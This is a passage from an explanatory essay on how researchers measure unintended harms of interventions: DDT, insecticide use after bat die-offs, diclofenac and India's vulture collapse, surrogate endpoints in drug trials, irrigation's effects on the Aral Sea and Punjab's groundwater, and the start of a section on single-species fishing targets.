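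### DDT against malaria, and its effects on birds and people

The gains and harms of DDT depend on where people used it. Malaria teams sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. In Sri Lanka, where spraying began in the mid-1940s, The Hindu reports that malaria cases fell from 2.7 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. WHO calls the introduction of DDT one of the critical turning points. According to UCSF (2012), malaria returned when funding declined and the country cut back on spraying and surveillance, with 1.5 million cases in 1967–68.

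This rebound is good evidence that the campaign had been suppressing malaria, but it can't show how much of the effect came from spraying and how much from surveillance. It is also unclear how many deaths DDT prevented. Sri Lanka's death rate fell sharply after the war, but health services were improving at the same time, and demographers disagreed about how much of the fall was due to spraying.

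The harm to birds came mainly from use outdoors, on farms and in forests. DDT built up in food chains, and its breakdown product DDE reduced the calcium in the eggshells of some birds of prey. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe compared old and recent eggs and found that peregrine falcons' shells had become about 19 percent lighter for their size since the late 1940s. Kestrels fed DDE also laid eggs with thinner shells. Chickens barely reacted, so a safety test on poultry could easily have missed the problem. Peregrines recovered after countries restricted DDT, though captive breeding also helped. The known mechanism, the feeding experiments and the recovery make this evidence much stronger than what we have for most omitted harms.

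The evidence on human health is less clear. In 2015 the WHO's cancer agency classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans, based on sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people. One of the more worrying studies used blood samples taken from pregnant women in California between 1959 and 1967. By age 52, daughters of the women with the highest DDT levels had nearly four times the breast cancer risk of daughters of the women with the lowest. The study had only about 100 cases with blood samples, so the size of the effect is uncertain. People whose homes are sprayed can have higher exposures, but there is less long-term evidence about them.

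A single harm ratio for DDT would hide the difference between indoor spraying and farm use. The ratio was probably well below 1 for indoor spraying in places with severe malaria. It was probably much higher for farm use, because the gain was smaller and farm use caused nearly all of the damage to birds.

### Bat deaths and infant deaths

White-nose syndrome, a fungal infection of bats, provided a way to look for harm from insecticides that farmers use legally today. It appeared in New York in 2006 and spread across North America. Affected populations of at least three species have fallen by more than 90 percent, according to the US Geological Survey's *White-Nose Syndrome and Bat Health*. Bats eat many crop pests, so farmers in areas that lost bats had a reason to spray more.

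Frank, who also co-wrote the vulture study, treated the disease as a natural experiment in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions* (2024). The study compared how insecticide use and infant mortality changed in affected counties with how they changed elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between counties, but it assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the disease. The sample had 1,185 counties, 245 of them affected, according to Ynetnews' *The Bat Epidemic and Infant Mortality*.

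After the disease arrived, insecticide use rose by 31.1 percent relative to unaffected counties and infant mortality rose by 7.9 percent. In a summary of the study, Frank estimates 1,334 additional infant deaths between 2006 and 2017 and values them at $12.4 billion, or about $9.3 million per death. Crop revenue fell by nearly 29 percent. As a check, Frank looked at infant deaths from accidents and violence, which insecticides should not affect, and found no change.

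Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bats, bugs, and babies* that these results do not show that insecticides killed infants. Several of them work on pesticide safety at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, and they acknowledge that the finding, if true, would imply a massive failure of toxicology. They object that Frank linked the disease to insecticide use, and separately to infant mortality, but never tested whether insecticide use and mortality were related. They also point out that the 95 percent confidence intervals for mortality include zero in most individual years. The result became statistically significant only when Frank grouped the years in pairs. From the fourth to the fifth year after detection, the estimated effect on mortality fell while the effect on insecticide use kept rising.

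Frank replies that the sudden arrival of the disease provides better evidence than a direct correlation would, in a passage quoted in *Critical discussion of recently published claims of a causal relationship* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025). Farmers use many chemicals whose effects may not add up simply, so the data are poorly suited to estimating how deaths rise with dose. This is a reasonable defence of the design, since a direct correlation could also reflect other differences between farming areas. But the design works only if the loss of bats affected infants solely through insecticides. The fall in crop revenue is an obvious alternative, because poorer families may have worse health. Frank tested for changes in economic conditions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

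The critics also object to Frank's timing. Frank used the detection of the disease as a stand-in for the loss of bats, but confirmation lagged suspected infection by zero to four years. Frank subtracted the median delay of two years from every county's date, so some dates could be wrong by two years in either direction. The disease also didn't shrink every colony. At a dam in Michigan, the number of hibernating little brown bats did not decline after the fungus arrived.

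The most serious difficulty may be the size of the effect. Using estimates of how many bats had died, Frank found that the median county loss, 100,000 bats, raised infant mortality by 0.007 deaths per 1,000 births. The increase in the main analysis was 0.54, about 77 times as large. Frank warned that the surveys behind the bat counts were not designed to represent whole counties, and poor measurements tend to make an effect look smaller, but they probably don't explain a gap this large. The study gives fairly good evidence that farmers sprayed more after losing bats, but the figure of 1,334 deaths is much less certain.

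### What plots, models and natural experiments miss

Field plots clearly show what a spray did to the crop, but they are too small to show what happens when a whole district is sprayed. They also can't show effects on people or on birds that hunt over a wide area. Laboratory tests are even narrower. Sánchez-Bayo notes that standard toxicity tests cannot detect indirect effects, because those effects depend on how species interact.

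A researcher can simulate those interactions for any number of generations, but only among the variables in the model. Janssen and van Rijn's models include predators and their food, but not the pest's evolution. A version for Indonesia would therefore have left out the new types of planthopper that could feed on resistant rice.

Natural experiments can detect harm without a complete list of its causes, but they need a comparison group that escaped the exposure. If insecticide drifted from affected counties into the others, Frank's method would underestimate the harm. It would entirely miss harm that rose equally everywhere, so it is poorly suited to a chemical as widespread as DDT. It also doesn't show how the harm happened. According to an article posted by the University of Chicago, Frank does not know how the infants were exposed, and the results do not fit exposure through food. Marx-Stoelting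 and colleagues suggest measuring insecticides in people's bodies, along with local bat numbers and each farm's insecticide use, which would directly test the route from spraying to infants.

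## Measuring the harm of drugs that passed their tests

Few interventions get as much formal testing as drugs, but a drug can pass its tests and still kill. It can kill people who never took it, as diclofenac did, or kill patients through an effect that the tests did not measure. Researchers found diclofenac's harm by comparing Indian districts, and found the harm to patients in randomized trials that counted deaths.

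### Diclofenac after its patent expired

The company that is now Novartis introduced diclofenac for human patients in 1973. Indian farmers began using it on cattle only after the patent ran out in the early 1990s and local companies started making cheap generic versions. According to sales data that Frank and Sudarshan bought, the price of the injectable form, which vets use most, fell by more than half between 1991 and 1996.

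In 2004 the conservation scientist Rhys Green and colleagues calculated that the drug could explain the whole collapse in vulture numbers if somewhere between 1 in 760 and 1 in 130 carcasses contained a lethal dose. So few would be enough because many birds share each carcass and vultures breed slowly. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* summarizes surveys driven along the same roads from the early 1990s to 2007. Over that period, the white-backed vulture fell to 0.1 percent of its earlier numbers, and the other two affected species together fell to 3.2 percent.

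### Districts with and without good vulture habitat

Frank and Sudarshan had no vulture counts from before the collapse, so they used maps of where each of the three species could live. They calculated how much of each district fell within these ranges, and classed 75 districts as highly suitable for vultures and 78 as less suitable. They then compared how registered death rates changed in the two groups between 1988 and 2005, using the difference-in-differences method that Frank also used for bats.

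The maps show only roughly where vultures lived. When Frank and Sudarshan tested the approach on 376 North American bird species, counties it classed as highly suitable had about a third more birds than the rest. The less suitable Indian districts therefore probably lost vultures too, which would make the comparison understate the harm.

Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until 1993 and then diverged. By 1996 the death rate in the highly suitable districts had risen by 0.65 per 1,000 people relative to the others, and by 2005 the increase was about 1.4. However, states register deaths, and some may have improved their records faster than others. Frank and Sudarshan's preferred estimate allows each state its own steady trend, which reduces the average effect for 2000–2005 from 1.26 deaths per 1,000 to 0.48. That is a rise of 4.7 percent relative to the national death rate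 of 10.2 per 1,000.

They convert this into 104,386 extra deaths a year, relative to a sample population of 430 million. Applying 0.48 deaths per 1,000 to all 430 million people would give about 206,000 deaths, so the calculation must include a step they do not spell out. The published figure fits if they applied the effect only to the highly suitable districts and those districts held about 217 million people. At $665,000 per life, a value other economists had estimated for India, the deaths amount to $69.4 billion a year.

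### From carcasses to human deaths

A group of vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, and their stomach acid kills most of the bacteria they swallow. Dogs and rats leave flesh behind and spread disease. Without vultures, farmers left carcasses at dumps on the edges of towns or threw them into rivers. Almost no Indian city had an incinerator for carcasses.

The evidence for each step is uneven. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996, and feral dogs were more common in good vulture habitat. But India had no systematic count of feral dogs until 2012, so they may have been more common there all along. In towns in districts highly suitable for vultures, faecal bacteria in water more than doubled relative to towns elsewhere, and dissolved oxygen fell, as it does when flesh rots in water. These readings come from an irregular set of monitoring stations and fluctuate widely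 from year to year. The death records did not give causes, so nobody knows how many of the extra deaths were due to rabies and how many to dirty water.

Frank and Sudarshan's most informative check uses livestock. If rotting carcasses caused the deaths, the loss of vultures should have raised death rates most where there were many livestock. In the highly suitable districts, death rates rose by 0.62 per 1,000 more where livestock numbers were above the median. In the other districts, livestock made almost no difference. They also reassigned the "highly suitable" label at random 1,000 times, and the real estimate exceeded more than 99 percent of the random ones. The effect remained when they left out any single district or state, and hospitals, roads and literacy changed similarly in the two groups of districts.

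### Better death records as a rival explanation

The main threat to the estimate is that registration of deaths may have improved while the true death rate stayed the same. India's registers captured only about half of all deaths. Before the collapse, they showed 4.2 deaths per 1,000 people in the highly suitable districts and 5.3 in the others. Literacy was also lower in the highly suitable districts, so their records may have had more room to improve. If the true death rate was about 10 per 1,000, registering an extra 5 percent of all deaths would add 0.5 per 1,000 to the recorded rate, as much as the entire estimated effect. The state trends account for steady improvement across a state, but not for faster improvement in some of its districts.

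Incomplete records could also make the estimate too low. If the registers missed half of the extra deaths as well, the true increase was about twice the measured one.

Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues (2024) make the case for better records in *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?*. Using the original data, they found no significant correlation between overlap with vulture habitat and the change in death rates. When they compared districts within each state, those most suitable for vultures had the larger increase in death rates in only 4 of 10 comparisons for 2003 and 6 of 11 for 2005, which is what chance would produce. Several of them work on vulture conservation, so they had no obvious motive to play down the birds' value. They do not rule out that losing vultures harmed people.

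They found that districts with low death rates at the start had the largest increases later, and took this as a sign of improving registration. This part of their argument is weak because random fluctuation produces the same pattern. A district with an unusually low count in one year tends to return to normal. They also used a different cutoff from Frank and Sudarshan to separate suitable from unsuitable districts, and their death rates for 1993 average about 0.4, roughly a tenth of the rates Frank and Sudarshan report. The two teams may not have been analysing the same quantity.

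In an open review of the critique, McCartney (2024) found its test of the registration explanation very hard to follow. Dalvi and colleagues had pointed out that rabies was declining across India, but McCartney replied that this is compatible with the vulture hypothesis as long as the affected districts did worse than the others. His main objection was that neither team had adjusted death rates for age, so a district with an ageing population would appear to be getting less healthy. One version of the analysis in Frank and Sudarshan's appendix does control for the age mix, and it estimates an effect of 0.40 per 1,000, with a margin of error that only just excludes zero.

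Frank and Sudarshan's own tables give a stronger reason for caution. When they widened the sample to 324 districts and kept the controls for state trends, the estimate fell to between 0.16 and 0.26, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The livestock result also fell, from 0.60 to 0.18, when they compared districts only with others in the same state and year. Vulture habitat varies little within most states, so these comparisons discard much of the real signal along with the noise, but they show that the finding relies heavily on differences between states.

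The timing of the divergence, the livestock pattern and the polluted water make it likely that losing the vultures killed people. The number of deaths is much less certain. The estimates range from 0.16 to 1.26 per 1,000, which corresponds to about 35,000 to 270,000 deaths a year when applied to the same 217 million people.

### Why the ban did not bring the vultures back

After the 2006 ban, farmers kept treating cattle with diclofenac sold for people. In 2015 the government limited the human version to single-dose injections, which made treating a cow less convenient.

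Farmers had a practical reason to evade the ban. Meloxicam, the safe alternative, costs about the same, but Frank and Sudarshan report that it takes roughly four hours to work in cattle, while diclofenac takes 15 minutes. Another substitute, aceclofenac, turns into diclofenac inside the animal. The government later banned several other painkillers that poison vultures, but undercover checks still found the banned drugs widely available in pharmacies, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024).

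The decline slowed after the ban. But if one contaminated carcass in a few hundred is enough to shrink the population, a ban that most farmers obey can still fail. Conservationists now breed vultures in captivity and release them. Choudhary (2026) reports in *India's vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes* that electrocution is a growing threat to the birds.

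### Why drug trials use surrogates

Diclofenac given to cattle harmed people who had never been near the treated animals. Trials of human drugs at least measure effects in people who take the drug, but they often rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a heart-rhythm reading or a cholesterol level.

The main reason to test a drug on a reading instead of on deaths is that the trial can be much smaller. Suppose 5 percent of patients would die during a trial without the drug and 4 percent would die with it. By the standard formula, researchers need about 6,700 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the same drug cuts the share of patients with an abnormal reading from 80 percent to 40 percent, about 20 patients per group are enough. The reading also changes within weeks, while the deaths may take years.

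A drug's effect on the risk of death can be written as

change in risk = b × s + u,

where s is the change in the surrogate, b is the change in risk that each unit of the surrogate causes, and u is the drug's effect through every other route. A trial with a surrogate endpoint measures only s. Researchers usually estimate b from patients who were never given the drug, by checking whether those with worse readings die sooner. That can mislead them if the reading is only a sign of the disease and does not cause the deaths. The trial leaves u out altogether, so any harm in u runs through an omitted variable.

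Nobody manipulated the readings in the two trials below that ended badly, unlike the gamed measures excluded earlier, such as the rat tails in Hanoi. The drugs did improve the readings, but they killed patients in some other way.

### Irregular heartbeats and cholesterol

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. The trial first gave each patient a drug and checked that it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, so the drug had already met its target in everyone in the main comparison.

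Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate. The usual explanation is that they slow the electrical signal through the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in muscle already short of blood. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped early when it too increased deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

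Torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues tested it in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007). All 15,067 patients took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72 percent and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25 percent. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 on the statin alone, and Pfizer, the sponsor, ended the trial early.

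Both b and u seem to have gone wrong. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure by about 5 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Earlier trials had already shown the rise in blood pressure. Later drugs of the same type largely avoided these effects. One, evacetrapib, more than doubled HDL but did not prevent heart attacks. People who inherit a gene variant that raises HDL don't have fewer heart attacks either, so higher HDL was probably more a sign of good health than a cause of it.

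LDL has been a much more reliable target. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (1994), 4,444 patients with heart disease took either the statin simvastatin or a placebo for a median of 5.4 years. Simvastatin lowered LDL by 35 percent and deaths by almost a third.

| Trial | Change in the surrogate | Deaths on the drug | Deaths in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide and flecainide | Extra heartbeats suppressed | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
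| Torcetrapib | HDL up 72% | 93 of 7,533 (1.2%) | 59 of 7,534 (0.8%) |
| Simvastatin | LDL down 35% | 182 of 2,221 (8.2%) | 256 of 2,223 (11.5%) |

Many later statin trials found the same thing, with larger falls in LDL preventing more heart attacks. But a surrogate that works for one drug doesn't show that another drug is safe. In a large trial in the 1970s, clofibrate, an older drug, lowered cholesterol and reduced non-fatal heart attacks, but more of the treated men died. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL. These trials can't show how often surrogates fail, since doctors remember the first two because they ended badly. The follow-ups of cancer drugs described earlier are a better guide.

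### What each method can detect

The heart-rhythm trial produced a clear answer in ten months with about 1,500 patients. Random assignment made the two groups alike in everything except the drug, and the investigators could establish who had died. Frank and Sudarshan needed 18 years of records from 153 districts, and other researchers can still argue about whether more people died or more deaths were merely recorded.

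Both methods detected harm that nobody had predicted, because both counted deaths from all causes. Echt and colleagues did not need to know how the drugs killed, and Frank and Sudarshan did not need to separate deaths from rabies and deaths from dirty water. The methods differ in whose deaths they could count. Even a perfect trial of diclofenac in cattle, with every animal followed until it died, would have found no harm, because it would not have counted human deaths. Researchers could have randomized whole districts and recorded human deaths, but vultures fly long distances to feed, so the drug would have killed birds from the untreated districts too. Researchers would also have needed some reason to suspect that a cattle painkiller could affect human health.

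Frank and Sudarshan suggest a cheaper safeguard, testing new chemicals on species that an ecosystem depends on. Scientists identified the cause of the collapse partly by giving diclofenac to captive vultures, so such a test could have revealed the danger in 1993 if it had used a susceptible species. When Rattner and colleagues gave diclofenac to American turkey vultures in 2008, the birds tolerated more than 100 times the dose that kills the Indian species.

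## Measuring the water and soil lost to irrigation programs

Crops take about 70 percent of the water people withdraw worldwide, according to *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* by Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018). Governments have expanded irrigation to grow more cotton and grain, and many now pay farmers to irrigate more efficiently. Both kinds of programme can meet their targets while a lake or aquifer shrinks. To measure the damage, researchers first have to work out where the water goes.

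### How a field can save water while its basin loses it

Some of the water that a farmer withdraws passes through the crop or evaporates from the soil. Hydrologists count this water as consumed, because nobody else in the basin can use it. The rest, called return flow, drains into a river or seeps into an aquifer. So

withdrawal = consumption + return flow.

Irrigation efficiency is roughly the share of withdrawn water that the crop consumes. Suppose a farmer withdraws 100 units of water from a river. The crop consumes 60 and 40 return to the river, so efficiency is 60 percent. The farmer then installs drip irrigation, which delivers water straight to the roots, and withdraws 80 units. The crop now consumes 72 and 8 return, so efficiency rises to 90 percent. The farmer withdraws 20 fewer units but returns 32 fewer, so the basin loses 12 more units than before.

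Water consumption can rise because drip irrigation reaches plants that used to get too little water, or because the farmer uses the saved water on more land. If a drip subsidy aims only to lower withdrawals, it succeeds, but its target omits the flow left for everyone downstream.

The result also depends on where the return flow ends up. Fields in the Aral Sea basin in Central Asia produced about 34 cubic kilometres (km³) of drainage water a year in the early 1980s, according to *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (Micklin, 1988). About 21 km³ went back to the rivers. The other 13 km³ evaporated in the desert or collected in hollows, so reducing that part would have been a real saving.

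Grafton and colleagues conclude that more efficient irrigation rarely frees water for cities or the environment, and that governments need to measure water across whole basins and cap extraction. In Policy Forum, they complained that in May 2018 a United Nations panel of 11 national leaders had recommended incentives for efficient irrigation without recognizing that these could increase water consumption.

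### Efficient sprinklers in Kansas

Some of the best evidence from actual farms comes from Kansas. Many farmers there used centre pivots, long pipes on wheels that circle a well and spray the crop. State and national programmes helped them pay for nozzles that hang closer to the ground and lose less water to the air. Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, found that the new nozzles did not reduce the water farmers applied to a given crop, and that total pumping rose because farmers changed what they planted.

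According to K-State Research and Extension, the water that Kansas farmers applied in a season fell by 24 percent over 20 years, mostly because they replaced furrows with sprinklers. This figure measures water applied, not water consumed. Flooded furrows return much more water to the ground than sprinklers do, so consumption could have stayed level or even risen, as in the drip example.

Farmers saved water where the law limited their pumping. In Sheridan County, a local plan required them to cut irrigation by 20 percent, and they cut it by 31 percent, Iowa Public Radio (2021) reports. Harvests were slightly smaller, which suggests that the crops consumed less water, but profits rose. Along Walnut Creek, farmers switched from furrows to centre pivots after the state imposed limits, according to Kansas Public Radio's *30 years ago, these Kansas farmers were told to use less water* (2023).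 The more efficient equipment helped them stay within the limits, which also kept them from using it to pump more.

### Cotton and the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea has no outlet, so its size depends on how much water the Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers bring to replace what evaporates. Soviet leaders wanted that water for cotton. National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* traces the policy to a 1918 decree. The Soviet Union was a net exporter of cotton by 1937, and official figures show its harvest roughly doubling between 1960 and 1980. Uzbek officials invented some of that harvest to meet their quotas, but the real increase was large.

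Micklin gives figures for the sea before the decline and in the 1980s:

| | Before the decline | In the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| River inflow per year | 55 km³ (1926–60 average) | 5 km³ (1981–85 average) |
| Area | 68,000 km² (1960) | 41,000 km² (1987) |
| Volume | 1,090 km³ (1960) | 374 km³ (1987) |
| Salt per litre | 10 g (1960) | 27 g (1987) |
| Commercial fish catch | 48,000 tonnes (1957) | None |

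Farmers in the basin irrigated 3 million hectares in 1900 and 5 million in 1960, but the sea's level hardly changed over that period. As they took more water, the rivers flooded their deltas less, so less water evaporated there, which roughly offset the extra withdrawals. From the 1960s, the drop in evaporation could no longer offset further withdrawals. Anyone relying only on the record up to 1960 would have concluded that irrigation did not harm the sea.

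The evidence linking irrigation to the shrinkage is about as strong as such evidence can be. The yearly gaps between inflow and evaporation add up to about 620 km³ from 1960 to 1985, most of the 716 km³ the sea had lost by early 1987. Drought contributed, cutting the flow from the mountains by about 27 percent in dry years in the 1970s. But by 1980 irrigation was consuming 80 km³ a year, twice as much as in 1960, out of an average mountain flow of 111 km³.

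A campaign to use water more efficiently did not help much. Between 1980 and 1987, irrigation withdrawals fell from 18,500 to 13,700 cubic metres per hectare, and from 120 to 104 km³ in total. Micklin had no consumption data for 1987 but thought consumption had probably stayed near its 1980 level, because the irrigated area had grown by 17 percent and crops were using a larger share of the water.

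The evidence for the other harms is more mixed. Twenty of the sea's 24 native fish species disappeared as the water became saltier, and a fishery that had reportedly supported 60,000 jobs ended. The salt dust is also well documented. Satellite images confirmed 29 large storms between 1975 and 1981. The estimate that wind carried 43 million tonnes of salt a year from the dry seabed is much rougher.

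The local climate seems to have changed too. At Kungrad, south of the sea, the average May temperature was about 3°C higher in 1960–81 than in 1935–60. This is a before-and-after comparison at one town, so it can't separate the effect of losing the sea from a wider change in the weather. However, large lakes moderate nearby temperatures, and Octobers became cooler, as one would expect if the sea had stopped doing so. The growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by about 10 days, which forced some cotton plantations to switch to rice, so the programme was damaging its own cotton target there.

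The harm to health is the least certain. Soviet reports blamed worsening drinking water for intestinal illness and throat cancer along the lower rivers. The water did get worse, but poverty, poor medical care and pesticides from the cotton fields could also have made people ill. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to give a reliable number of deaths.

### What the planners foresaw

Micklin, citing Soviet publications from the 1950s and 1960s, shows that experts predicted during the planning that irrigation would greatly reduce the Aral Sea. Some called this a worthwhile trade because a cubic metre of river water earned far more on a field than in the sea. A few even thought it desirable for the sea to end up as a small brine lake. *Multinational Monitor* therefore oversimplified in 1990 when it reported that planners did not consider the effect on the sea, although several scientists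 had warned that it would shrink.

The lost fishery was therefore at least partly a trade-off, so it doesn't clearly pass the third test for an omitted variable. People who lived by fishing had not agreed to it, but that is an objection to how the planners weighed the harm.

The experts did consider salt dust, but decided it would not be a problem. They expected the sea to leave mostly harmless calcium salts at first, and later a hard crust of sodium chloride that would hold the more toxic salts in place. But toxic salts appeared early and no crust formed. Experts also dismissed any effect on the climate beyond the shore. The world model included both effects, but with values so close to zero that they had no influence on the decision. In practice this was the same as omitting them, and because a few scientists had warned of serious harm, the omission belongs to the second of the three grades.

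The forecasts were also too optimistic about the sea itself. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* describes a 1975 commission that predicted a level of 46.3 metres in 1990 and a salinity of 1.8 percent. The actual figures were 38 metres and 3 percent. The commission had assumed irrigation improvements that the authorities never made.

Almost certainly no one in 1960 could have foreseen that drying the Aral Sea would release carbon stored in its sediments. In *Drying of the Aral Sea reshapes the anthropogenic carbon inventory of Central Asia*, Marcé and colleagues (2026) estimate that the exposed seabed has released about 204 million tonnes of carbon since then, plus or minus 53 million. They compared areas that had been dry for different lengths of time and treated the differences as a record of change. When these emissions are counted, the basin is a source of carbon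 rather than the absorber it was presumed to be.

### A recovering north and a dying south

By 1990 the Aral Sea had split in two. In 2005 Kazakhstan, with World Bank support, completed the Kokaral dam, which holds the Syr Darya's water in the smaller northern part. This northern lake grew from 2,800 km² in 2006 to 3,400 km² in 2020, and its salinity fell from 18 to 10 grams per kilogram, according to *Consequences of the Aral Sea restoration for its present physical state* (Kirillin, Shatwell and Izhitskiy, 2025).

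The annual fish catch had dropped to about 400 tonnes but has since risen to between 7,500 and 8,000 tonnes, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Water supply plan to Aral Sea almost 100% fulfilled for first time*. This is the best evidence that salt and lost inflow destroyed the fishery, because it recovered only in the part of the sea where both were reversed.

The recovery is still fragile. Aq Zhaiyq's *Обмеление Каспия и экосистема Арала*, a Kazakh news report, gives the northern lake's volume as 18.9 km³ in 2022 and 23.4 km³ in 2026, both below the 27.5 km³ at which Kirillin and colleagues say it stabilized. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Steps Up Aral Restoration, Water Infrastructure and Conservation Reforms*, reports that salinity had fallen to 7.9 grams per kilogram by July 2026. The government plans to rebuild the dam and raise the volume to 34 km³ within five or six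 years.

The southern Aral Sea has nearly disappeared. Its eastern basin covered 10 hectares in October 2025, according to a regional water assessment, *Оценка водохозяйственной ситуации в Приаралье на 1 ноября 2025 года* (2025). The western basin had shrunk to 1,868 km², about half its 2012 area, and held 207 grams of salt per litre, roughly six times as much as the ocean. CAWater-Info's *Water management situation in the Aral Sea basin* reports that the only surface water to reach the southern sea in 2024 was 0.6 km³ of farm drainage. The northern and southern parts together now cover less than a tenth of the sea's 1960 area.

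### Punjab's falling water table

The Indian state of Punjab has lost water from underground, where nobody could see it. During the Green Revolution, the government began buying wheat and rice at guaranteed prices. Punjab's rice harvest grew from about a quarter of a million tonnes in 1960 to more than 10 million in recent years. Punjab and neighbouring Haryana now supply nearly 40 percent of the rice that the central government buys, according to The Secretariat's *India's Groundwater Crisis Deepens*.

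Much of the water for this rice comes from wells with electric pumps. In 1997 the state made farm electricity free. Farmers had previously paid a flat monthly fee based on pump size, so an extra hour of pumping already cost them nothing. Free power removed the remaining reason to keep pumps small.

Wells show the decline directly. The water table was once deeper than 15 metres under less than 1 percent of the state, but by 2004 it was that deep under more than a third. Satellites provide a separate check. NASA's two GRACE satellites orbited the Earth one behind the other, and the distance between them changed slightly as the gravity beneath them varied. A region that loses water loses mass, so its pull weakens. The magazine *Eos* reports that the measurements showed Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan had together lost more than 109 km³ of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. That is an average of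 roughly 18 km³ a year.

A well shows the depth of the water table at one spot, and that depth can change quickly in a wet season. After severe floods in 2025, water rose in 57 percent of Punjab's monitored wells and fell in 42 percent, according to Rozana Spokesman's *MP Sahni Demands Immediate Package for Groundwater Rejuvenation in Punjab*. GRACE covered large areas evenly, but it could not measure individual districts, and researchers needed models to separate groundwater from soil moisture. Since the two methods have different weaknesses and both found a long decline, there is little doubt that it happened.

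According to the newest official assessment, summarized in Down To Earth's *Punjab's groundwater crisis*, Punjab extracted 26.32 km³ of groundwater in 2025–26, 152 percent of the 17.29 km³ available for use. Irrigation took 24.95 km³ of this. Extraction exceeded the yearly recharge of 19.14 km³ by about 7 km³, enough to cover the state to a depth of 14 centimetres.

This figure is lower than the Central Ground Water Board's 2025 figure of 156 percent because the estimate of available water rose, not because extraction fell. The 2025 assessment put extraction at 26.27 km³ and the available supply at 16.80 km³, according to NDTV's *Punjab's farmers dig deeper as groundwater levels keep falling*. The supply estimate may have risen partly because the new assessment gives more weight to water seeping from canals.

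CGIAR's *When the remedy is worse than the disease* attributes 63 percent of the fall in Punjab's water table over two decades to government rice purchases at guaranteed prices. Farmers grew the rice because of those prices and could afford to irrigate it because electricity was free. The effects of the two policies therefore overlap, much as those of insecticide and vulnerable rice varieties did in Indonesia, so the remaining 37 percent can't simply be assigned to electricity and everything else.

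The economist Sardara Singh Johl warned the government in the mid-1980s and urged farmers to grow less rice. "No one listened," he told Eos. Whatever planners knew in the 1960s, the omission was of the second grade by the mid-1980s and is now of the third. Rice still covers more than 87 percent of the land Punjab's farmers plant in summer, according to Vidura's *Punjab sticks to paddy amid depleting groundwater*.

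### Salt and waterlogged soil

Canals can instead raise the water table, because water leaks from them and from the fields they feed. If the water table comes within a metre or two of the surface, roots get too little air. The soil also draws water upward like a wick, and when this water evaporates it leaves salt behind.

Salt builds up even in well-drained soil unless some water carries it away. River water with half a gram of salt per litre sounds harmless, but at 13,700 cubic metres per hectare, the Aral basin's rate in 1987, it would bring nearly 7 tonnes of salt to each hectare every year. Plants take up the water and leave almost all the salt. To keep the soil from getting saltier, the drainage must remove as much salt as the irrigation brings:

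salt per litre in drainage = salt per litre in irrigation water × (water applied / water drained).

In the drip example, 40 of the 100 units drained away at first, so the drainage was 2.5 times as salty as the river. Afterwards, only 8 of 80 units drained away, so the drainage was 10 times as salty as the river. The more efficient field would therefore return less water, of much worse quality. If the crop couldn't tolerate soil that salty, the farmer would have to apply extra water to flush out the salt.

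Flushing was one reason irrigation took more water from the 1960s on, which added to the Aral's troubles. Wind then carried salt from the seabed back towards the farms. The 43 million tonnes that fell each year on 150,000 to 200,000 km² come to 2 or 3 tonnes per hectare, probably less than the irrigation water brought. But the dust also fell on pastures that nobody flushed, and it could damage crops directly if it landed while they were flowering.

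The harm from salt is hard to measure across a whole region because some dry soils were salty before anyone irrigated them. A survey therefore needs earlier readings or comparable land without irrigation. Punjab has falling water tables in the centre of the state and waterlogged, salty land in parts of the southwest, so a single average for the state would hide both problems. The state is now expanding canal irrigation to reduce pumping. That should help where wells are running dry, but in the southwest it could raise water tables that are already too high.

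## Measuring the ecosystem effects of single-species fishing targets

Fisheries agencies often aim for the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a stock of fish can replace year after year. The calculation usually treats each stock as if it lived alone. But forage fish, such as sardines, anchovies, herring and sandeels, are the main food of many larger fish, seabirds and marine mammals. A fishery can therefore meet its target and still leave other animals short of food.

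### What the formula leaves out

The simplest way to calculate MSY comes from a model that the biologist Milner Schaefer published in 1954. Let B be the total weight of the stock, or its biomass, and K the biomass it would reach without fishing. Each year the stock grows by

growth = rB(1 − B/K),

where r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. A small stock adds little because few fish breed, and a stock near K adds little because it is crowded. Growth peaks where its slope, r(1 − 2B/K), is zero, which is at B = K/2. Putting that back into the formula gives a maximum yield of rK/4. With r at 0.4 a year and K at 1,000,000 tonnes, the target is 100,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 500,000.

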